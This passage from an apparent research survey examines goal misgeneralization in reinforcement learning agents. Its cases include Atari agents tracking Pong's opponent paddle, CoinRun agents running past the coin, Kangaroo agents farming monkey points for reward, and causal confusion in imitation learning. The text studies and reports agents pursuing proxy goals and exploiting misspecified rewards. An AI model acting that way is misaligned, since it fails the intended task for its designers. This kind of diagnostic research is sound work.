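| C51 | 5 → −13 | 32 → 0 | not tested |
| i-DQN | 19 → −18 | 33 → 0 | 3,225 → 1,037 |
| PPO | 18 → −15 | 31 → 8 | 1,406 → 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 9 → 6 | 33 → 35 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| People | −15 → −12 | 18 → 36 | 238 → 287 |
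| Random play | −21 → −21 | 0 → 1 | 138 → 126 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers computed

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are a player's scores in the original and the changed game, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A result of −100% means that the player is now no better than random. Subtracting a separate random score for each version corrects for changes that simply make points easier or harder to get by accident.

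For the human comparison, the researchers used 15 games with one variation of each. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. That left 128 (134 in one passage of the paper), or eight or nine per game. Average scores rose on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze.

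On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10, and the other agents did worse. The researchers picked variations where most agents did badly and where they expected people to do well, so these results can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Their wider test covered 17 games with up to four variations each. Every agent's overall score also dropped significantly in that test, although IMPALA's average stayed above the expert human average. IMPALA handled all three changes in the table well. Its large losses came in games such as Boxing, River Raid and Kangaroo.

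The human results have weaknesses as well. Everyone played the changed version last, after more practice, and the sample instructions for Freeway stated that the cars had stopped. People played Pong poorly both before and after the change, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap heavily. The study gives decent evidence that most of the changes made the games no harder for people, but it can't show that each one made its game easier.

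### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong variation tests a suspicion that came from reading an agent's rules. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can follow. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them such as distance and speed, and picks an action using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. When the researchers inspected their Pong agent's tree, they found that it compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

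They then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

To check whether ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an agent's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that was playing properly. Such a map can show that the ball has some influence, but not what the agent uses it for or what the agent would do if the ball and the opponent were at different heights.

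Stopping the opponent is a better test than hiding it. Hiding it removes something that was in every training image, so a network might fail just because the picture looks strange. Stopping it leaves every object looking the same and breaks only the link between the opponent's height and the ball's. An agent that tracked the ball would have had little reason to miss it.

There is also good evidence that this version is no harder to learn. In the first HackAtari study, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 when the opponent stopped moving. PPO agents trained on the changed version from the start scored 18.1 on that version.

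The shortcut wasn't necessary, either. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their inspectable agent could use, the agent learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

### A wrong goal or a poor way of finding the ball?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents learn misaligned policies, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that an agent that had properly learned a task would cope with any change that makes no part of it harder. For Pong, this argument is convincing within limits, because most of these agents depended on the opponent's movements, which a good player shouldn't do.

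Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues go further and class such shortcuts as goal misgeneralization. But a policy can depend on the wrong thing without having the wrong goal. Suppose the courier robot has learned to find parcels by following a postal clerk who always walks straight to them. When the clerk stops for coffee, the robot stops too. It may still be trying to collect the parcel, using the clerk as a guide. Similarly, a Pong agent that uses the opponent to work out where the ball is could still be trying to win, and the flaw would be in its perception.

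The agent could instead have the proxy goal of staying level with the opponent, which in training usually put its paddle in the ball's path. Under both explanations, the agent will miss when the opponent stops, so we can't tell from the scores which one is right. It would be evidence for the proxy goal if the agent could locate the ball without help and still gave up points to stay level with the opponent.

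One result favours the perceptual explanation. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive simplified images, in which masks pick out the objects and remove the background. Two versions of these agents scored 12 after the opponent stopped, compared with −15 for PPO with the ordinary image, even though they too could still see the opponent. Plausibly, an agent relies less on the opponent if it can see the ball clearly. The masks might instead have led the agents to learn a different goal, but that seems a less direct explanation.

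### An easier task can look strange to a network

A change that people find trivial can give a network inputs unlike any it has seen. One variation of Boxing changes only the colour of the agent's boxer, from white to red, yet the scores of all six agents fell from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1. Agents like these usually receive greyscale images, in which a red boxer is darker than a white one and so looks more like its black opponent. The change may therefore have made the boxers harder for the agents to tell apart, while people could still distinguish them by colour.

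Freeway gives another reason for caution. In a second variation, the cars also stop, but at the edge, according to its label. PPO made 39 crossings in this version, compared with 8 in the one in the table, and MDQN made 40 instead of almost none. IMPALA made fewer, 11 instead of 35. It's hard to think of a goal that would make the position of harmless cars matter to an agent. But a policy that had learned to wait for nearby cars to pass might wait forever beside one that never moves.

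*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's performance can depend heavily on the form of its input alone. The agents receive a list of objects with their positions and velocities. The researchers shuffled the order of the list, which has nothing to do with what an agent is trying to achieve, and left the game unchanged. Agents with a simple network lost 85% to 93% of their performance. Agents with a transformer, a type of network that here ignores the order, lost almost nothing.

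They also compared two ways of describing positions. One measures each object's position from a fixed point on the screen. The other measures it from the player's own character, or in general from an important object that they call the anchor. If the whole scene moves by some amount c, the relative position stays the same:

(p + c) − (a + c) = p − a

where p is the position of an object and a is that of the anchor. An agent with relative positions can therefore learn a response once and use it anywhere on the screen, whereas one with absolute positions has to learn it again for each place.

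On the HackAtari variations, switching to relative positions cut the average loss from 30% to 4% for the transformer and from 62% to 7% for the simple network, with the reward, training and network unchanged. The simpler explanation is that the agents had failed to connect similar situations in different parts of the screen. A wrong goal could also explain the original losses, but only if the change of coordinates gave the agents a better one. That is possible, because the form of the input can affect which solution training finds.

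The same study shows that an agent can look robust or fragile depending on the test, so any such description should name the change tested. An agent that plays from the screen image lost only 7% on these HackAtari variations, but 88% when the researchers shifted the whole picture by trimming its empty border. Derstroff and colleagues covered fewer games than the 2025 study and a different set of variations, so the two sets of losses aren't directly comparable.

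In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents given a list of objects coped well with new colours, and the inspectable ones, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 variations. But all the object-based agents still had large losses on most of the changes to gameplay. Better perception removes some causes of failure, but the remaining failures could come from a wrong goal, a missing skill or another fault in how the agent uses what it perceives.

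### When the change removes the reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. One variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431. The six agents, which had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original game, scored between 0 and 81.

Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points in the original game than climbing to the joey. The agents' goal was wrong in a sense, but they were doing what the reward encouraged, so this is goal misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

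The agents may not have known how to reach the joey either. In the first HackAtari study, PPO agents trained from the start on the version without monkeys and coconuts also scored 0, as did PPO agents trained on Donkey Kong without its barrels. People easily reached the end of the level in both games. The researchers explain that during training the agents never came across the reward for finishing the level, so they had nothing to learn from. They trained for only 10 million frames, and more training might have helped. Still, if even an agent trained on a version of a game can't play it, another agent's failure on that version is poor evidence about what that other agent has learned to pursue.

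### Checks to run first

Before calling a change irrelevant, a tester can run several checks. Most need only the simulator and the trained agent.

1. Compare the rules, rewards and available actions before and after. One River Raid variation lets the player shoot only when an obstacle is unavoidable, and the Bank Heist variation changes how much a robbery pays. A good player might need a new strategy in either game.
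2. Train a new agent on the changed version from the start. If it does as well as an agent trained and tested on the original, the change has not made the task harder to learn. The Pong variation passes this check, and the Kangaroo variation fails it.
3. Look at the input that actually reaches the network, after any shrinking or loss of colour. The information that the agent needs should be as easy to make out as before.
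4. Test the agent on another change that is about as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected cue intact. In Pong, the tester could recolour the opponent and let it go on following the ball. An agent that also fails this test may simply be reacting to a strange picture.
5. Try several sizes and versions of the change. When the shields in Space Invaders moved by one pixel, PPO and i-DQN scored slightly higher than in the original game, while DQN lost about two-thirds of its score. If the result depends heavily on details like these, the agent's perception is a likely cause.
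6. If people are the yardstick, have half of them play the changed version first, and don't tell any of them what has changed.
7. Measure the agent's score on the original task, and record its behaviour as well as its score on the changed one. In Pong, the useful observation would be whether the agent's paddle moves to the height of the motionless opponent or just misses the ball in no particular pattern.

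## Separating the intended goal from its proxies

Stopping the opponent in Pong lowered most agents' scores, but we can't tell from the scores what the agents were pursuing. A decoupling test, which separates the intended goal from a suspected proxy, can give better evidence because the tester sees which one the agent goes to.

### Building the test

The tester first asks what else was always true when the agent received its reward. For the courier robot, the obvious answer is that it was beside a blue door, but it may also have been at the end of a corridor or under a lamp. The tester then places the parcel far from one of these candidates, with both visible and within reach, and keeps everything else as it was in training. The positions of the parcel and the candidate should vary from trial to trial, or a robot that goes to whichever is nearer will seem to prefer one of them.

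The tester also needs to know how often the agent would reach each object by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured this in a small maze that contained one visible and one invisible object. An agent heading for the visible object stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time, so the paper counted 80% as a full preference. Without this measurement, an agent that always headed for the same object would have seemed to have a slightly weaker preference than it did.

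An average can also hide where an agent succeeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze's walls and starting point fixed, put the target in each of 122 squares, and mapped the results. Some agents succeeded at only some positions, and that share grew as training included more levels that separated the goal from its proxy.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues changed the game to always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained agents on 100,000 generated levels. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

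An agent that simply runs to the right will often collect the coin anyway. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That score alone is little evidence that the agent had even partly learned the intended goal, because a script that only moved or jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. They thought the small difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

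Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would hit the coin if it ignored it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level hit it somewhat more often than this. The coin may therefore have attracted them slightly, though far less than the end of the level did.

### Two proxies that lead the same way

Running past the coin is evidence against the intended goal, but it fits at least two proxies, moving right and reaching the tall wall at the end. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. If it had even a 3% chance of stopping each time, the probability of it never stopping would be only about 3%.

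This favours "move right", but it doesn't rule out the wall as the goal. In training, the episode ended when the agent took the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little reason to learn what to do after reaching it. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall once might also have carried on.

Langosco and colleagues' agents have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine which actions to reinforce. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent went through it, but the actor kept moving right. One network had learned two different proxies, so a tester who inferred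 the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

In an earlier account of the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described "move right" as a proxy in the agent's actions, since no single feature of the image corresponds to it as a yellow shape does to the coin. A tester who listed only objects and places as candidate goals would therefore miss it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post about the experiment, points to further ways of separating "travel right" from "reach the end of the level". The tester could start the agent somewhere other than the left edge, or build levels that do not end on the right.

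### Cheese, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to a random place, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Koch and colleagues had described this agent, like the one in CoinRun, as having learned to "move right", but the later description, that it learned to go to a location, seems better. An agent in a maze often has to move left or down to reach the upper right corner, so a preference for moving right would not be enough.

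A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one made sense. To separate the goal from the proxy, Langosco and colleagues changed quantities instead of positions, giving the test mazes twice as many keys as chests.

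The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. An agent that had always been short of keys might stock up out of caution, which could explain the detour but fits poorly with the attempts to reach the pictures. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

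The 2022 post discusses a similar case, in which an agent gathers apples for reward and picks up shields for protection against monsters. Researchers trained it in short episodes full of monsters and tested it in longer ones, where it kept collecting shields after the monsters ran out. The post lists three goals that would have worked about equally well in training: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while monsters exist, or collect exactly five shields and then apples. Only the first matches the agent's behavior in the longer episodes.

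### Putting the separation into training

If a few test levels can separate the goal from the proxy, an obvious remedy is to include such levels in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of 2% was enough to reduce goal misgeneralization greatly, and larger shares helped more. The result also shows that the same kind of network can learn to fetch a randomly placed coin, so the task itself was not too hard, though it doesn't show that the original agent could have done so.

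We shouldn't treat 2% as a standard amount, because the share of separating levels needed varies between environments. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right, and trained each agent with a larger region than the last. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simpler grid mazes and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training needed about 10% in a corner maze and in a version of keys and chests, but about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the dish was the proxy.

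To avoid having to choose a share in advance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods that look for levels with high regret. The regret of a policy in a level is

regret = (best possible return in the level) − (return the policy achieves there)

A policy that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A method that keeps selecting high-regret levels will therefore train the policy on more and more levels where its proxy fails. If a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return on the intended goal is provably within the same margin of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later.

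One practical method stored the highest-regret levels it found and replayed them. Another also made small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of the levels separated goal from proxy, and some worked with fewer. The best combination, editing with an exact calculation of the best possible return, was robust in all three mazes at every share of such levels above zero.

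That calculation is possible only because the mazes are simple enough to solve. When the editing method instead estimated the best possible return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The estimates were misleading because high returns are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce. All the methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which might not be true if the designers never considered those levels.

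### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent had learned to pursue an object's color or its shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

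Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the test. The game draws its image at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely from the agent's view about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent had no choice between the two. Even when visible, the objects took up only one to four pixels.

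A rough calculation can assume that the two objects vanish independently, that the agent goes to the visible object when it sees only one, and that it is equally likely to reach either when it sees neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem in 65% of trials, and one that always chose the gem when it saw both would reach it in 85%. The reported 89% is closer to 85%, so the agent probably did prefer the gem, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the no-preference rate were 50%.

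For their own experiments, they used mazes of 5 by 5 squares, removed the dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the sequence of training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, compared with about 96 for an agent moving at random.

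Most of the 100 agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, with little loss of skill. If the agents had simply valued colour over shape, the change from red to green should not have mattered.

The explanation probably lies in how the network receives images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. An agent that used only the red grid would not notice a green line on a black background and would go to the gem. The researchers replaced the maze's textures with black, trained 100 new agents, and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no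 strong preference. How much an agent favoured green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

This explanation is incomplete. It shows why an agent that relies on the red grid would ignore the green line, but an agent that relies on the green grid can see both the green line and the yellow gem. If it still prefers the line, shape must play some part. One agent, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it valued lines first and green second. Colour alone also fails to explain another result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid contains the target, and tested them with a yellow line and a red gem. Both are fully visible in the red grid, yet about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. They said they could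 not explain this.

### The same training, a different goal

Since only the seed differed, these agents' preferences depended partly on luck. To look for outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. White appears in all three grids, so there are more ways to find it.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly capable. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was capable in every test. Agent-2875 strongly favoured purple lines, and did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The first two differ from other agents in what they choose, but the third also has a capability failure, which is why the researchers recorded the number of steps as well as the choice.

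An outlier this rare is easy to miss. If one agent in 512 behaves like Agent-439, a study of 100 agents has about an 82% chance of containing none, and a researcher would need to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one. With 512 agents and 11 tests, we should also expect some odd results by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one of their outliers, a slight circular preference among three colours, as almost certainly noise. A clean result from one agent may not carry over to another trained with the same data, reward and network, so anyone who must judge a particular agent needs to test that agent.

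### Preferences that survive further training

An agent's earlier training can also affect what it pursues, as Brown and Young found with 108 agents. Twelve agents each trained on a different object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these, trained further on a second object. For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

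The single score that Brown and Young gave each object is an Elo score, a measure that comes from chess. If object A has score V(A) and object B has score V(B), the agent chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

This is a strict form of consistency. If the agent chooses A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at odds of 2 to 1, it must choose A over C at odds of 4 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy averaged 89.7% across almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. This figure excludes pairs in which the agent had almost no preference.

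Training did not require the agents' preferences to be consistent, because agents had learned to reach one object at a time. Because of this consistency, a tester can estimate an agent's preferences from some pairs of objects and predict its choices in others.

Preferences from early training can persist through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, when trained on a red cross, an agent that already sought red objects learned a much weaker preference for the cross shape than a new agent did.

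### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting such preferences, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the real network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if not.
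2. Represent the agent by ten latent variables, w. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
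4. Simulate a stage of training. If p is the probability of reaching the training object when it is alone in the maze, change w in small steps that increase p + τh(p). Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a larger τ represents a less reliable agent.
5. If there is a second stage, keep the w from the first stage and repeat the simulation with the new object.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

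All agents share the same S, τ and starting value, which total 57 numbers. The method predicts an agent's choices from its training history without using any test of that agent.

The simulated training has a simple solution. For an object that is alone in the maze, log((1 − p)/p) = −v, so the direction in which w changes is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The change stops when v reaches 1/τ. By then, the value of any object x has changed, after training on object g, to

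v_new(x) = v_old(x) + [1/τ − v_old(g)] · k(x, g) / k(g, g)

where k(x, g) = φ(x) · SSᵀφ(g) measures how similar the two objects are to the network. Training on g raises the value of everything that resembles g, and the increase is larger the further g's own value had to rise. Putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into this formula gives the values below.

| Object | Before training | After red cross | After red diamond | After blue diamond, then red cross |
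|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | −0.04 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | −1.72 | 2.21 |
| Blue diamond | −1.57 | −1.80 | −0.24 | 1.17 |

The last column shows why early goals persist. Blue diamonds hardly resemble red crosses, so the second stage lowers their value only from 1.43 to 1.17, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross values them at −1.80. The blue cross, which appeared in neither stage, ends up with the highest value because it combines a feature from each. An existing preference can also limit a new one. An agent trained on the red diamond already values the red cross at −0.04, so that value has to rise by only 1.47 to reach 1.43, compared with 2.81 for a new agent. The cross shape therefore gains about half as much value.

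Across all the agents, the method's average error was 0.151, on a measure where 0 is perfect and treating all outcomes as equally likely gives 0.368. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. A version that used both stages but left out their order had an error of 0.153, so order adds little to the predictions overall. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, its error in predicting the choices of agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from guessing.

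The agents all used one algorithm and one type of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed for each training history. Given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, some of the differences between individual histories could be due to chance. The patterns that Brown and Young found by averaging over many histories are more reliable.

### Guessing the proxy in advance

Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, whereas Brown and Young's tended to favour shape. The most obvious difference between the studies is how much detail the agents could see. In the original maze, a line or gem was often only a few pixels across, which is enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. Brown and Young drew each square of their maze at 16 by 16 pixels, so the agent could distinguish a cross from a ring. They attribute the preference for shape to the type of network, which other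 researchers have found also favours shape when classifying images. The studies also used different networks, colours and shapes, and no experiment changed these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Brown and Young's agents did not consistently prefer shape to colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In the table, the first agent would choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 82% of the time, while the second would choose a red cross over a blue diamond 55% of the time. The cross was the easiest feature to learn and black the hardest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

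The 2022 post suggests a more general rule, that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it, and training is more likely to find one of them. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler in this sense than "pick up the coin and go to the end". One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many settings produce them. Brown and Young's results support this view to some extent, because a preference an agent learned early limited what it learned later.

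Simplicity is also hard to judge from outside. To a person, the yellow line had two features, colour and shape. The network received three grids of numbers, and finding the line in the red grid was probably about as simple as finding it in the green one. A preference for simple goals therefore doesn't predict which one the network will learn, and the random seed seems to have determined the result. To guess a proxy, a tester should start with the network's input and ask which parts of it would have been enough to earn the reward. It would also help to train a few small agents on objects with known features and measure which features they pick up, as Brown and Young did. Such guesses can help a tester decide what to test first, but the examples here give little reason to rely on them without testing.

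### When nobody has thought of the proxy

A decoupling test compares only the goals it separates. Suppose the company moves the parcel away from the blue door and the robot still fetches it every time. This is good evidence that the door isn't the robot's goal. But if every new spot is also under a lamp, the robot could pass the test by seeking lamps. The colour experiment had the same problem. Langosco and colleagues' choice between a yellow gem and a red line could show whether the agent favoured colour or shape, but not that it relied on one part of the colour. That became clear only when Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried lines of other colours.

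Nobody has to name the proxy to train on high-regret levels, but levels that expose it have to be available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' replay-only method cannot help if no training level separates the goal from the proxy. Their editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. An editor that can move objects but not recolour them won't reveal that an agent is following a colour.

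Armstrong and colleagues used software to propose candidate goals. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and their algorithm compared the images with those from training. It produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between pictures of the two, and after further training on the chosen one, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, without asking anyone, collected it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it on a single game with a proxy that was already well known, so we don't yet know whether it would find an unexpected one. It also needs examples from the new environment in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior.

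A tester can also try many changes without a particular proxy in mind and look for behaviour that no candidate predicts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran one such test with two invisible objects on a black background. An agent that had learned only to go to a visible line should have wandered for around 96 steps before hitting one of them. Some agents averaged only 38, and the researchers do not know how. These agents may have learned to search the maze efficiently, which would be a skill and not a goal, but none of the colour or shape preferences in the other tests would have predicted their speed.

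## Causal confusion in imitation learning

The game-playing agents described so far learned from rewards, whereas an imitation learner usually has only recordings of an expert, with no record of the expert's goal. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation recorded with it. A policy can do this very well by relying on something that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion, and it can make a policy fail in use even after it performed very well in training.

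### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the driver was braking for pedestrians and the light came on as a result.

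The wrong rule can be very accurate on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for 40 frames each. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only in the 10 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, so its accuracy is 99%. When the policy itself drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes. If something made it brake once, it would never release the pedal.

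Testing the policy on held-out recordings would not reveal the fault. The same driver produced them, so the light follows the driver's braking there too, and the policy would again score about 99%. The fault appears only when the policy's own actions determine whether the light is on.

De Haan and colleagues describe this with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Let X(t) be the observation at time t and A(t) the expert's action. The previous observation and action together are Z(t) = [X(t−1), A(t−1)]. For the car, the graph has three arrows:

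- Z(t) → pedestrian in view at t, because the earlier scene largely determines the present one.
- Z(t) → brake light on at t, because the light shows the earlier braking.
- Pedestrian in view at t → A(t), because the driver brakes for the pedestrian.

The light and A(t) are correlated only because both depend on Z(t); no arrow runs from the light to A(t). De Haan and colleagues therefore call Z(t) a confounder. When the policy drives, its own actions become part of Z(t), and the correlation can change or disappear, while the arrow from the pedestrian to the correct action stays the same.

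An intervention can distinguish the cause from the correlate. In the illustrative recording, the driver is braking in 195 (97.5%) of the 200 frames where the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would be braking only 20% of the time, the same rate as in the whole recording. In causal notation, the first probability is P(A | light on) and the second is P(A | do(light on)). De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets every probability of the second kind right must have the correct causal graph.

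### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues produced the fault deliberately by giving imitators the expert's previous action. They used MountainCar (in which a car must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the policy's numerical inputs. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games.

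With enough demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's performance. The policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, these policies had a lower validation loss, meaning they predicted the expert's held-out actions better, yet they scored fewer points.

For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the networks could see where the car had recently been.

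| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, and the better held-out score rules out simple memorisation of the training recordings. However, the table doesn't show what the network relied on, and the ranges for collisions overlap heavily. The experiments with the added action are stronger evidence because the researchers knew which input was irrelevant.

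### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies for many possible causal graphs at once and then experiment to find the right one.

1. Describe each observation by n separate factors. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, trained so that each number would capture a different aspect of the picture.
2. Represent each candidate graph by a list G of n zeros and ones, where 1 means that the factor is a cause of the expert's action. There are 2ⁿ such lists.
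3. Train a single network f for all of them. For each training example, draw G at random, set the factors marked 0 to zero, and have the network predict the expert's action from what is left and from G itself. The objective is to minimise

 E_G[ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ]

 where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and ℓ is the prediction error.
4. Find the best G by intervention, either by running the policies or by asking the expert.

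With 30 factors there are more than a billion graphs, too many to try. The method therefore assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount to a graph's score, so it estimates only one weight per factor and a constant. To intervene by execution, it draws a graph G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights. It runs the corresponding policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then fits w to all the results so far by linear regression and draws again. At the end, it keeps the most probable graph.

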